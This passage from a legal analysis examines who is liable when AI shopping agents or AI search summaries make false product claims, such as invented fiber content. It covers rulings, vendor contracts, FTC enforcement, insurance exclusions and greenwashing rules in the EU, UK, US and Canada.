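New Zealand's Commerce Commission published its guidance on November 18. The commission's deputy chair, Anne Callinan, said that using AI "does not shift that accountability and responsibility" (Xinhua, *New Zealand regulator issues AI guidance for businesses*, 2026). According to News Wire, the guidance also covers tools that a business buys from another company.

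New Zealand businesses need reasonable grounds for their product claims, and the commission warns that AI output "alone is not necessarily evidence that a claim is true". So if the shirt shop used AI to write its catalog and its agent then repeated "organic cotton" from it, the shop couldn't rely on the catalog entry as evidence. It would need something like a certificate or the manufacturer's specification.

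Neither document creates new law, and a court could disagree with either regulator, but both are a good guide to which cases the regulators might bring. In New Zealand, the maximum penalty for a business is NZ$600,000 per breach, and penalties for several breaches can add up to more. In August 2026 a court ordered the company behind The TV Shop to pay NZ$1,104,000 for several kinds of misconduct, including positive reviews by staff who didn't disclose that they worked there. The case didn't involve AI, but the same act would apply to a chatbot's false claims.

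Other 2026 rulings have concerned AI companies more than shops. The Munich court LG München I (2026) treated Google's AI search summaries as Google's own content. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July Google failed to end a defamation case over false AI statements about the American activist Robby Starbuck. That decision only lets the case continue. Shops seem to have faced few or no public penalties so far for product attributes their AI agents invented.

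### Whether attribution should depend on care

The best argument against the Hamm approach is that it ignores how careful a company has been. Härting, a German law firm, points out that a company can hardly foresee every answer when it sets up an AI assistant, and will probably learn about a violation only from the faulty answer itself. Aesthetify's repair doesn't refute this, because it showed only that the clinic could block an error it already knew about, which is much easier than predicting one.

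The shirt shop could reduce its error rate from 2% to 0.1% and still give 100 false answers a month. Under the Hamm reasoning, all of them would be the shop's own statements, and any that could affect a purchase might be unlawful. A competitor or an association could also look for errors. If 2% of answers are false and the errors are independent, someone who asks 50 questions has a 64% chance of getting at least one.

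Blocking errors also makes an agent less useful. Aesthetify's filter removes the word "Facharzt" from every reply, so the chatbot presumably can't tell patients which of the clinic's other doctors are specialists. A shop that responded to every warning letter by blocking words could end up with an agent that can't discuss fabric.

These are real burdens, but a company already accepts similar ones when it hires people. If a receptionist had given the same three answers, the clinic would have been responsible, however well it had trained them. A more lenient rule for chatbots would reward a company for replacing its receptionists with software. It would also be hard to reconcile with the UPC case, in which unintentionally giving one customer wrong information once was enough for a violation.

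Courts also give some weight to a company's precautions when deciding whether it must pay. The €250,000 fine applies only to a culpable breach of the order, so Aesthetify could defend itself if the chatbot unexpectedly got around a well-designed filter. DLA Piper suggests that courts may be "effectively holding companies strictly liable" for their chatbots. That description fits the injunction in Hamm well, but it fits *Moffatt* less well because the tribunal there found negligence.

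A test based on care would also be hard for customers to use. The association had no way to verify the clinic's account of how the chatbot worked, so it formally disputed that account. The court could leave the dispute unresolved because it did not affect the result. If it had, the association would probably have needed an expert and access to the contractor's files.

The shop knows that customers will ask about fabric, so it can have the agent quote the catalog's fiber line or say that it can't answer, without having to predict every sentence the agent might produce. If its supplier's software can't do that, the shop can choose a different supplier, but its customers have to use the agent the shop picked.

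## Software suppliers, insurers and assistants run by other companies

A shop that has compensated customers for its agent's false claims may want to recover the money from the supplier that set up the agent or the developer that trained the model. Whether it can depends mostly on the contracts it accepted before the agent went live, and standard contracts usually leave the cost with the shop.

### Recovering the cost under the contract

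The shop would look first for a warranty (a promise about the quality of the service) or an indemnity (a promise to cover claims by other people). In late November 2026, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* contained no warranty that answers would be accurate. The terms required a business customer to judge whether an answer suited its purpose and whether a person should review it first, and to tell its own users that factual statements "should not be relied upon without independently checking their accuracy".

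The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement makes the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and for evaluating their accuracy. OpenAI promises that its services will broadly match their documentation, but one wrong answer about a product is unlikely to break that promise.

Both companies offer indemnities, but only for intellectual property claims. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, describe the indemnity for outputs in the same way. If the agent reproduced someone's copyrighted product description, the developer might cover the shop's legal costs. The indemnity wouldn't cover a customer's claim that the agent had described polyester as organic cotton.

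Sometimes the shop has to cover legal claims against the developer. Under OpenAI's agreement, the customer covers third-party claims related to its application or content, and the agreement's liability cap doesn't apply to that duty. So if a misled shirt buyer sued OpenAI, the shop could have to pay OpenAI's lawyers. Anthropic's equivalent clause is narrower and covers claims related to the customer's inputs or to breaches of certain usage rules. But catalog records are also inputs, so Anthropic might argue that the clause covers a buyer's claim about a shirt's fabric.

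OpenAI and Anthropic generally limit their liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and both exclude lost profits. Suppose the shirt shop pays one of them $1,000 a month and has to refund $40 to each of 1,000 customers, or $40,000 in total. It could recover at most $12,000, and only if it proved a breach. OpenAI's cap doesn't apply to gross negligence or willful misconduct. Anthropic's terms have no such exception, but its cap applies only as far as the law allows.

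The developer's warning is likely to work better than the shop's, because the shop is a business that agreed to check the answers and its customers never agreed to do so.

A contract with the supplier may be more useful, because the supplier configured the agent and its catalog search. But suppliers can pass the developer's terms on to their own customers, and Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* lists three software agreements that do this with Anthropic's accuracy warning. A large retailer could negotiate better terms, such as a warranty that the agent will quote the catalog's fiber line word for word, or an indemnity for claims caused by faulty retrieval. A small shop that rents a ready-made agent normally has to accept the standard terms.

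The shop also needs evidence of what went wrong. If the log shows that the search fetched the wrong shirt's record, the obvious claim is against the supplier. If the model received the right record and still wrote "organic cotton", the shop again faces the developer's disclaimers. If the record itself was wrong, the shop would turn to the manufacturer. American textile law provides for written guaranties that cover this situation.

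### The FTC and the Rytr order

A regulator doesn't need a contract with a supplier to take action against it. Under a theory called "means and instrumentalities", the FTC can pursue a company that gives others the means to deceive the public. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) traces the theory to *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery* (1922), in which a company had falsely labeled its clothing as wool. The company argued that it had deceived nobody, because the shops that bought the clothing knew the labels were false. The Supreme Court still held the company responsible, because it had given the shops the means to defraud their customers.

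In 2024 the FTC applied the theory to Rytr, a company that sells an AI writing service. Rytr offered more than 40 tools, one of which wrote product reviews from a few keywords or a product title. According to the FTC's complaint, the reviews contained specific details unrelated to what the user had typed, so they would almost certainly be false for anyone who posted them. The FTC also called the service unfair because it was likely to flood the market with fake reviews. Rytr settled, and that December the commissioners voted 3–2 for a final order that banned it from selling any service dedicated to writing reviews.

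Ferguson, one of the two dissenters, noted that the complaint didn't identify a single published review. A customer could write an honest review by correcting the tool's draft. Ferguson argued that the majority's theory would also make lawbreakers of companies that make pencils and word processors. In his view, the maker of a tool with both lawful and unlawful uses should be liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use it to deceive. In *Waltham Watch v. FTC* (1963), for example, a clockmaker was liable because it knew that a company licensed to use its trademark was misleading buyers, and did nothing.

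Ferguson later became the FTC's chairman. On December 22, 2025, a date given in Wiggin and Dana's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order*, the agency announced that it had withdrawn the order with Rytr's consent. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* accepts that a supplier can be liable in at least three situations:

- It gives sellers deceptive marketing material, which they use on consumers.
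- Its product is inherently deceptive.
- It knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break Section 5.

The FTC concluded that the complaint fit none of them. Rytr's records showed that some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but the complaint didn't allege that Rytr knew of any deceptive use, or even that anyone had published the reviews. The unfairness charge failed because the complaint hadn't adequately alleged any injury to consumers. The FTC also gave the policy reason that the order placed an undue burden on AI innovation, contrary to President Trump's executive order and AI Action Plan. A future commission could easily drop the policy reason but would find it harder to dismiss the missing evidence.

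The shirt shop's supplier is in a weaker position than Rytr in one way, because the shop's agent sends its answers straight to customers, while Rytr's users decided whether to post each review. The FTC could argue that the supplier's software produces finished marketing claims, not drafts. However, in its 2025 order, the FTC treated generated text as something customers make with the tool, so the current commission would probably want proof that the supplier knew about the false claims. That proof would exist if the shop had forwarded 50 complaints about "organic cotton" and the supplier had left the search unchanged. A model developer that had never heard of the complaints would be much safer.

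### Product liability and purely financial loss

Some plaintiffs may argue that the agent was a defective product, as the law firm FKKS predicts. Product liability law lets an injured person sue a manufacturer without a contract, and often without proving carelessness. But it rarely helps someone who has only lost money.

American courts call this limit the economic loss rule. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), a case about faulty ship turbines, the Supreme Court reasoned that tort law protects people's safety, while contract and warranty law deal with goods that aren't worth what the buyer paid. A buyer who received a polyester shirt instead of an organic cotton one therefore has a contract or warranty complaint, as does a shop that had to refund a thousand such shirts. The rule varies by state, and some states make an exception for negligent misrepresentation.

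The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, so both suppliers and model developers can be liable under it. But it compensates only for death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of data that isn't used professionally. Its preamble states that purely economic loss should not by itself lead to liability.

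The result could be different if the agent wrongly told a customer with a latex allergy that a shirt's waistband contained no latex, and the customer got a severe rash. That is a personal injury, and the supplier couldn't use a liability cap in its contract with the shop to limit the customer's claim.

The customer would still have to show that a wrong answer makes the software defective. Courts have been reluctant to treat bad information as a defective product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though one of its columns mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), an American appeals court rejected claims by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. Both cases were about printed text,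 and a judge may find it easier to call a wrong answer a defect when the software is made to answer questions.

### What insurance covers

The shirt shop's ordinary liability policy probably never covered a claim about misdescribed fabric. Many American businesses buy commercial general liability insurance on a standard form written by the Insurance Services Office (ISO). The form covers bodily injury, property damage and a list of advertising wrongs, such as disparaging a competitor's goods. It excludes claims that goods don't match the quality stated in the seller's advertising, or that the advertising gave the wrong price.

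ISO's optional exclusions for generative AI, available since January 2026, would therefore make little difference to the "organic cotton" claim. They would matter more for the latex rash, or if the agent falsely told a customer that a rival's shirts were full of plastic. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force in August. Rosanes adds that the missing coverage was not replaced by any "admitted" product, meaning one from an insurer licensed in the buyer's state.

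Errors-and-omissions insurance fits this problem better because it covers financial losses from faulty professional work, but a retailer is less likely to have it than a software supplier. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that AI exclusions are spreading through these policies too. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, has drafted one that applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. Such an exclusion could hurt the shirt shop even if it appeared only in the supplier's policy, because a small supplier without cover might not be able to pay the indemnity it promised.

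Other policies don't mention AI. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that a think tank warned in September that this silence could lead to disputes. Clear exclusions may not prevent disputes either, and Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects fights over the new wording. If an employee used AI to draft a listing and then rewrote half of it, the shop and its insurer could easily disagree about whether a false claim in it arose from AI.

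In 2025 Armilla, an insurance startup, began offering specialist coverage through underwriters at Lloyd's of London for legal claims caused by underperforming AI tools. The policy pays when a tool does worse than the insurer initially expected. If the insurer expected 2% of the shirt shop agent's answers to be false and the rate stayed at 2%, the shop might have no claim, even though customers were still getting 2,000 false answers a month.

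### The Munich judgment on Google's summaries

When an independent assistant misdescribes a shop's goods, the shop has no contract with the company that runs the assistant. The most detailed European ruling on such a service concerns AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries Google shows with search results.

In January 2026, someone searched Google for a German publisher's online shop together with *Betrugsmasche* ("scam"), a word that Google's autocomplete had suggested. According to Google's AI Overview, the business was known for dubious practices, lured customers into unwanted subscriptions and frequently changed its name. The Overview also linked the publisher to unrelated companies. The first source it cited, a law firm's warning about other businesses, didn't mention the publisher.

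The publisher and one of its companies complained on February 2. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to the address they had used and pointed them to an online form. Three weeks later it asked for more information. On May 28, the Munich Regional Court (LG München I, case 26 O 869/26) granted most of the interim injunction they requested. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The case didn't involve damages.

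Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information. For ordinary search results, German law requires a search engine to act only after it learns of an obvious violation. The court held that an Overview is different because it is Google's own statement. The software had generated new text, with its own headings and advice. Above all, the text contained accusations that appeared on none of the linked pages.

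The judges also relied on Google's control over the Overviews. Only Google can influence the algorithms behind them, and it can check a summary against its source pages far more easily than it can investigate whether those pages are true. People need search engines to use the internet, but they can manage without AI summaries. If Google weren't responsible, the publisher would have had nobody to sue, since no website had made the accusations.

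Google's lawyers said users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that being able to disprove a statement doesn't excuse it, just as a newspaper is responsible for a misleading front page even if the article inside is accurate. If users had to check every link, the Overviews would also be much less useful than Google said.

Google couldn't use the exemption in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) for companies that host other people's information, because the statements were its own. The court left open whether Google has to check an Overview before anyone complains, because the publisher had complained. Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026), and there seem to be no reports of a result.

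### Applying the judgment to fabric

The court's reasoning about who made the statement applies easily to products. If an Overview described the polyester shirt as organic cotton and no linked page said so, the claim would be Google's own, just as the accusations against the publisher were.

The rest of the judgment is harder to apply, because it protects a company's reputation. "100% organic cotton" is false but flattering, so it would not have harmed the shirt shop's reputation. The shop would have a better case if an assistant told shoppers that an organic cotton shirt was mostly polyester.

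Even then, the shop might have to prove that the description was false. The Munich court made Google prove the accusations that seriously damaged the publisher's standing. But it refused to ban a statement that the publisher worked with a debt collection company, because the statement wasn't damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google and the publisher hadn't shown it was untrue. A court might treat a plain statement about fiber the same way, although a shop could usually disprove it with a laboratory test.

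A misled buyer, a competitor or a consumer association would have to rely on a different law. The EU's rules on unfair commercial practices apply to conduct directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product. An assistant that earns a commission or takes the order fits that description better than one that only answers a question. The ruling also gives little guidance on compensation, because German law doesn't require proof of fault for an injunction.

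In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue for broad operator liability. They compare an AI summary to a newspaper article because both rewrite information instead of passing it on unchanged. They calculate that Google produces 16,000 faulty summaries a second, based on more than 5 trillion searches a year and an error rate of about 10%. This figure is too high because it assumes every search produces an AI Overview. The real number is probably still large, and few people will have the publisher's incentive to complain when a summary gets a product's fabric wrong.

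### When none of the companies wrote the claim

Suppose a shop correctly lists a shirt as polyester, but an independent assistant tells a customer that it is organic cotton, and the customer buys it through a marketplace. Nobody at the shop, the marketplace or the assistant's company wrote the false claim.

The shirt shop has the best defense. It didn't choose the assistant and couldn't correct the assistant's instructions. EU sales law wouldn't treat an unrelated assistant's answer as a public statement made on the seller's behalf. The shop would weaken its position by repeating the claim in its own advertising or by paying the assistant's operator to promote the shirt. It will probably have to deal with the return anyway, since most customers would complain to the shop first.

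The marketplace is also fairly safe if it only displayed the correct listing. If the marketplace's own assistant invented the claim, the marketplace is the deployer, and the Munich reasoning suggests that the DSA's hosting exemption wouldn't protect it. Even when the information came from a seller, Article 6(3) of the DSA denies a marketplace the exemption from consumer-law claims if an average consumer would think that the information or the product came from the marketplace itself. An assistant that carries the marketplace's name and restates a listing in its own words could easily give that impression.

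In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability as publishers of information "provided by another information content provider". If a seller's listing falsely says "organic", a marketplace that displays it is normally protected. But the statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so an operator would struggle to claim that protection for a product attribute its assistant made up. During a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 doesn't protect AI-generated content that goes beyond selecting or digesting other people's material, but the Court didn't decide the question.

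A company whose assistant quotes a false listing word for word probably has a good defense. Its position is less clear when the assistant summarizes the listing, because the summary can add a false claim, for example by changing "natural feel" to "organic cotton".

Losing Section 230's protection wouldn't automatically make the operator liable, because the plaintiff would still have to prove a legal claim. A rival suing under the Lanham Act would have to show that the answer was commercial advertising, which is difficult if nobody paid for it. A buyer suing for negligence would have to show that the operator owed a duty of care to everyone who used the assistant. Readers who sued the publisher of a mushroom book lost on a similar point.

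### Recommendations of risky shops

Independent assistants can also send customers to the wrong seller. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, November 2026) reports on a test in which the company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy about 151 brands, whether the brands shipped internationally and what their regional websites were. Risky sites, such as copies of real shops or sellers of knockoffs, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's.

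Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% showed it without comment and 9% warned the shopper away. These figures measure where the chatbots send people, not how accurately they describe products.

Smaller brands were the most likely to be replaced by a scam site, and they are less able to afford a lawsuit like the publisher's. A shopper who pays a fake shop may never find out who runs it, which could leave the assistant's operator as the only company the shopper can sue.

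## Environmental claims and greenwashing enforcement

The shirt shop's agent made up the claim "100% organic cotton" and also called the shirt "sustainable". The first claim is false because the shirt is mostly polyester. The second is harder to test because "sustainable" has no precise definition for a shirt. Greenwashing means making false, vague or unsupported claims about a product's environmental merits, and many countries have special rules or guidance against it.

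### Claims that customers can't check

Environmental claims often concern what the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni called "credence qualities" in 1973, which customers can't easily judge even after buying. Customers can see a shirt's color before they buy it and find out whether it shrinks once they use it, but they can't easily tell how farmers grew the cotton. A laboratory can identify polyester in a finished shirt, but it can't reliably tell whether the cotton was organic. The proof is a trail of certificates from the farm to the shop, which customers rarely see.

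Customers soon complain when a shop's shirts shrink, but they may never complain when it sells ordinary cotton as organic, because they can't easily tell the difference. The shop can then charge the organic price without paying for organic cotton.

Vague words add to the problem. "Sustainable" could refer to water use, carbon emissions, factory wages or how long a shirt lasts. A customer may buy the shirt with one meaning in mind, and the shop can later defend the claim using another.

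The European Environmental Bureau's *New EU greenwashing law makes sustainable shopping easier* reports that three out of four products on the EU market carry some green claim, and that over half of those claims are vague, misleading or unfounded. The source is a campaign group's press release that links to European Commission pages. Because green claims are so common, a language model can easily add "sustainable" to a shirt description.

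### How four sets of rules treat green claims

| Rules | "Sustainable" without explanation | Certified claims | "Carbon neutral" through offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: Green Guides | Probably deceptive if customers take it as a general environmental claim | The certificate must be real, and the seller needs evidence for everything it implies | Allowed with sound accounting; the seller must disclose if the cuts are two or more years away |
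| EU: Directive 2024/825 | Banned | A public authority or an independently monitored scheme must stand behind the label | Banned for products |
| UK: Green Claims Code | Likely to mislead | The certificate supports only what it covers | Allowed if the seller explains the offsetting |
| Canada: Competition Act | Unlawful without an adequate and proper test | The certificate helps only if it rests on such a test | Unlawful without an adequate and proper test |

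The American rules are the mildest. The Federal Trade Commission's *Guides for the Use of Environmental Marketing Claims* (2012), known as the Green Guides, explain how the FTC applies its deception test to green claims. They aren't binding, and the FTC still has to prove deception in each case. The FTC began reviewing them in December 2022, but the 2012 text was still in force in July 2026.

The Guides tell sellers not to make unqualified general claims such as "eco-friendly". Customers could understand such a claim in many ways, and a seller is very unlikely to have evidence for all of them. "Eco-friendly: made with recycled materials" can be acceptable, but only if the explanation is prominent, nearly all of the product is made from recycled materials, and this makes it better for the environment overall.

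The FTC's 2012 notice on the *Guides for the Use of Environmental Marketing Claims* says the guides don't specifically address "organic", "natural" or "sustainable". CleanLink's *Federal Trade Commission Issues Revised "Green Guides"* explains that the FTC either lacked a basis for giving advice or didn't want to duplicate another agency's rules. The US Department of Agriculture's organic program, for example, covers organic claims about textiles. The FTC can still act against companies that use these words deceptively. In 2019 a cosmetics company called Truly Organic agreed to pay $1.76 million after the FTC accused it of selling products as "100% organic" when they contained non-organic ingredients.

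The EU has gone furthest. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024) adds several practices to the list of those that are unlawful whatever their effect on consumers. It bans:

- a generic environmental claim, unless the trader can demonstrate "recognised excellent environmental performance" relevant to it
- an environmental claim about a whole product that is true of only part of it
- a claim, based on offsets, that a product has a neutral, reduced or positive effect on the climate
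- a sustainability label without a public authority or a proper certification scheme behind it.

A claim is generic if the trader doesn't explain it clearly and prominently "on the same medium". The trader can normally demonstrate excellent performance with the EU Ecolabel or an official national equivalent, such as Germany's Blue Angel. But the directive's preamble says that excellent environmental performance alone can't justify the word "sustainable", because it also covers social matters such as working conditions. In practice, a trader who wants to use the word has to explain it on the same medium.

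The label rule now requires a certification scheme to have a monitor that is independent of both the scheme's owner and the seller. Singsit (2026), in *Oeko-Tex overhauls governance to align with new EU anti-greenwash laws*, reports that the textile certifier Oeko-Tex is already reorganizing to comply.

The directive took effect on September 27, 2026, as Clancy (2026) reports in *What to know about the EU's updated anti-greenwashing law*. The European Commission had opened proceedings in May against 20 member states that hadn't reported a complete national version, according to Linklaters' *The Directive on Empowering Consumers for the Green Transition*. Because a directive binds governments rather than shops, the new bans may not yet apply to shops in countries that haven't finished their national version. The older rules on misleading practices still apply there.

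The UK's Green Claims Code is guidance that the CMA published in 2021. Under the code, green claims should be accurate and clear, take account of the product's whole life, and be backed by evidence. The code is still current, and in January 2026 the CMA supplemented it with *Making green claims*, which explains who in a supply chain is responsible for a claim. The code isn't binding, but the CMA can fine a business for breaking the consumer law behind it.

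Canada puts the burden of proof on the business. Since June 2024, businesses have had to back claims about a product's environmental benefits with an "adequate and proper test". A word as vague as "sustainable" seems hard to test. Claims about a whole business needed evidence that followed an "internationally recognized methodology", which the law didn't define. In November 2025 the government introduced a budget bill, C-15, to delete that phrase and stop private parties from bringing greenwashing cases under these rules. The bill didn't change the product test requirement, so the shirt shop would need a test whether or not the bill passed.

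A Canadian company can face a penalty of C$10 million or three times what it gained from the claim, whichever is greater. It avoids the penalty if it shows that it took due care to prevent the violation, but the Competition Tribunal can still order it to stop. Testing its agent thoroughly would therefore help a shop more in Canada than Aesthetify could expect it to in Hamm.

### The shirt shop's "sustainable"

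In the EU, the agent's answer is probably unlawful even if it has no effect on the sale. The definition of a generic claim covers any written or spoken environmental claim in a commercial communication, including a chat reply. The shop has no ecolabel, and an ecolabel wouldn't be enough to justify this word.

The shop might argue that its product page explains the claim. The directive's preamble gives an "online selling interface" as an example of a medium, and the chat window and the product page could be parts of the same interface. The European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2026), which isn't binding, is narrower and says the explanation should be next to the claim or part of it. In any case, "60% polyester, 40% cotton" doesn't explain why the shirt would be sustainable.

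The result would probably be the same under American law, though it would take more steps to reach. The FTC would ask how a reasonable customer would understand "sustainable", which clearly sounds like a claim about the environment when it comes straight after "100% organic cotton". The shop has no evidence for any version of that claim.

A customer may also ask which of two shirts is greener. Under the directive, a trader whose service compares products on environmental grounds should explain its method, say which products and suppliers it compared, and describe how it keeps the information current. An agent that answers only "The blue one is greener" gives none of this information. It is unclear whether a shop's chat agent counts as a comparison service, but an independent assistant built to compare products looks very much like one.

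### Fashion companies without the evidence

In 2022 the CMA began investigating environmental claims by the fashion retailers ASOS, Boohoo and George at Asda. It was concerned that some products in their green ranges might contain as little as 20% recycled fabric. It later found some of the claims vague, according to Pinsent Masons. In March 2024 the three companies promised to state the percentage of recycled or organic fiber and to stop using words such as "eco" and "sustainable" without an explanation. They paid no fines, because the CMA couldn't then impose them itself for such claims.

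The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when making environmental claims* (2024) turned those promises into advice for the whole fashion sector. On publication day, the CMA announced that it had written to 17 well-known brands, according to HSF Kramer's *New CMA greenwashing guidance tailored to fashion*.

In July 2025, France's consumer authority fined a company in the online fashion group Shein €40 million. The company couldn't support its claims that it was environmentally responsible and was cutting its greenhouse gas emissions by 25%. The case also covered fake discounts, so it isn't clear how much of the fine was for the green claims.

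A month later, Italy's competition authority fined another Shein company €1 million for green claims alone. The authority found that Shein's promotion of its "evoluSHEIN by Design" clothing line could make customers think the clothes were fully recyclable, when they were not. Shein had also promised to cut its emissions by 25% by 2030, although they had risen in 2023 and 2024.

A Dutch regulator objected that H&M used the label "Conscious" without clearly explaining the benefits. In 2022, H&M agreed to change or remove its sustainability claims and donate €500,000 to sustainable causes, and the regulator imposed no sanction, according to Move the Needle's *Beyond greenwashing* (2026).

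### Partly recycled is not "sustainable"

The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which regulates British advertising on the industry's behalf, can't fine anyone. Its rulings are still useful because in them it explains exactly which evidence the advertiser lacked.

In the ASA's *Nike Retail BV* (2025), Nike advertised tennis polo shirts with the words "Sustainable Materials". The shirts contained at least 75% recycled material, and Nike had data showing that making recycled polyester emits less carbon than making new polyester. The ASA still upheld a challenge to the ad. It thought customers would take the ad to mean that the shirts did no harm to the environment from production to disposal, and Nike couldn't show that.

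The ASA interprets "sustainable", used without an explanation, to mean that a product does no harm at all, a standard no clothing company could meet. This makes it almost impossible to use the word unexplained, although British law has no outright ban like the EU's. It is also doubtful that many shoppers understand the word that way when they buy a shirt. The ASA based its interpretation on the CMA's guidance and cited no consumer survey.

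In *UNIQLO UK Ltd* (2026), the ASA ruled against Uniqlo for advertising fleece jackets with the words "Recycled Materials", even though the company supplied certificates from an international scheme. The ASA accepted that each garment contained some recycled material, but it thought customers would understand the ad to mean that the fabric was entirely recycled, and it found no proof of that. The shirt shop's agent could make the same mistake if it found a genuine certificate for part of a shirt's cotton and called the whole shirt organic.

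### How a summary drops the qualification

An agent can produce an unlawful claim from a product page on which every sentence is true. Suppose the shop sells another shirt, whose page says that it contains 40% organic cotton, that its bag is made from recycled plastic, and that the company invests in tree planting. A customer asks whether the shirt is good for the environment. The agent replies: "Yes! It's a sustainable, carbon-neutral shirt made from organic and recycled materials." Nearly every part of that sentence causes a problem in the EU:

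- "Organic" leaves out the 40%, so it misstates what the shirt is made of.
- "Recycled" moves a fact about the bag to the shirt. The directive's preamble uses almost the same example to explain the ban on whole-product claims.
- "Carbon-neutral" turns an investment that the company may advertise into a claim about the product that it may not make.
- "Sustainable" is a generic claim with no adequate explanation.

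The search step gave the model the right record here, so a test that only checked whether the agent had found the right product would miss all four errors.

Language models tend to overgeneralize when they summarize. In a 2025 article in *Royal Society Open Science*, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee examined 4,900 summaries of scientific texts by ten models. These were nearly five times as likely as human-written summaries to contain broad generalizations. Three of the models went further than the original text in 26% to 73% of cases, even when asked for accuracy. These rates may not apply to a shop, because the models are now old and a product page is much simpler than a medical paper. But a chat agent usually has to be brief, and dropping just the number from "40% organic cotton" changes the meaning of the claim.

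British regulators have rejected the usual excuses for leaving out such details. Nike said that a Google ad allows only 30 characters for the headline and 90 for the text, but the ASA replied that there was still room to explain. A chat reply has far more room. Calvin Klein advertised women's tops as "Responsibly sourced collections – Recycled, Organic & More", and the page the ad linked to said more about the materials. In *Calvin Klein Europe BV* (2026), the ASA noted that this text was near the bottom of the page, so customers could buy without seeing it. The text also didn't say how much of each top was recycled or organic.

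According to HSF Kramer, the CMA's fashion guidance warns against selling an "organic cotton cardigan" that is only 50% organic and suggests the name "Bright blue cotton cardigan with 50% organic cotton" instead. Such a name might also help an AI agent describe the product accurately, because a reply that repeats the full name includes the percentage.

### Green claims written by AI

There seem to be no reported cases of a regulator penalizing a green claim written by a chatbot or language model. No regulator appears to have published a test of how shopping agents answer environmental questions. The closest cases involve automated advertising.

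Superdry, another clothing retailer, ran a Google ad that promised "Sustainable Style". Google's software chose which page of Superdry's website each person saw after clicking. Superdry said its product pages gave details such as "100% organic cotton", and that it had certificates to support them. It also reported that 64% of the items it bought contained some sustainably sourced material. In *Supergroup Internet Ltd* (2025), the ASA upheld the challenge because the ad itself didn't explain "sustainable" and Superdry had no evidence covering its products' full life cycle. The ASA didn't say in its ruling who or what wrote the ad.

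Lewis Silkin, a law firm, interprets the Superdry ruling to mean that automation doesn't reduce an advertiser's responsibility. That goes a little beyond the ruling, because the ASA mentioned the automation only when describing Superdry's defense. The principle is clearer in *Phlo Technologies Ltd*, an ASA ruling about an online pharmacy. A Google tool had generated the headline "Weight Loss Injections" from people's search terms, and British rules forbid advertising prescription medicines to the public. According to Lewis Silkin, the ASA emphasized that using an automated format was no excuse. The firm warns that AI tools could similarly add words such as "eco-friendly" to an ad or remove a necessary qualification.

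The closest case to an invented attribute is an Adidas ad that read "Check Out Our Recycled Shoe Range Today". Adidas had no such range and couldn't identify the page the ad had linked to. Some of its running shoes contained recycled material, but the ASA upheld the challenge in *Adidas UK Ltd* (2026) because Adidas couldn't show that those shoes were entirely recycled. The ASA didn't explain in its ruling how the sentence got into the ad, so a person may well have written it.

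The ASA found all these fashion ads with its own AI system, which scans advertisements for possible violations. The ASA is unlikely to find a false claim in a private chat this way.

### Rules that could cover other AI claims

Legislators could apply parts of greenwashing law to what agents say about performance, safety or price. Placing the burden of proof on the trader would work especially well when an agent invents a product attribute, because the trader will have no record to support it.

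The disadvantage is that companies may stop making true claims. When Canada adopted its rule in June 2024, the Pathways Alliance, a group of oil sands companies, removed all the content from its website. *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing* (Gros, 2026) points out that European companies now face a ban on unfounded claims without a clear way to prove that a claim is true. A separate EU proposal to verify green claims in advance has stalled. Under a similar rule for all product claims, a shop might tell its agent to refuse questions it could answer correctly. For claims about fabric, the shop can avoid this by keeping the manufacturer's specification on file.

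Bans on whole classes of claim are easier to build into software, because nobody has to judge whether a sentence is misleading. The shop can tell its agent never to call a product "sustainable" or "carbon neutral", and it can search its logs for those words. But a crude word filter would also block "green", so the agent couldn't call a shirt green, and it would miss "kind to the planet", which the EU would probably treat like "eco-friendly". A ban also makes little sense for "organic cotton", because some shirts are made of it.

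For claims like that, a required qualification is more suitable. A rule could let an agent call a blended shirt organic only if it gives the organic percentage in the same reply. Under the Commission's view that the explanation belongs next to the claim, giving the percentage three messages later would be too late, since the customer may already have bought the shirt.

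## Fiber content and textile-labeling law

American textile law requires a seller that mentions one fiber in a written advertisement to name the product's other fibers too. The law also defines each fiber and limits how far a stated percentage can be from the actual content, so a laboratory test can settle most disputes about whether a fiber claim is correct.

### How a laboratory checks a label

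Congress passed the Textile Fiber Products Identification Act in 1958, and the FTC enforces it. The act, reproduced in the FTC's *15 U.S.C. § 70*, requires a label listing each fiber's generic name and percentage by weight, from largest to smallest. Fibers below 5% normally appear as "other fiber", unless they have a definite function, as 4% spandex does in stretchy clothing. The label must also name the country of origin and a company responsible for the product.

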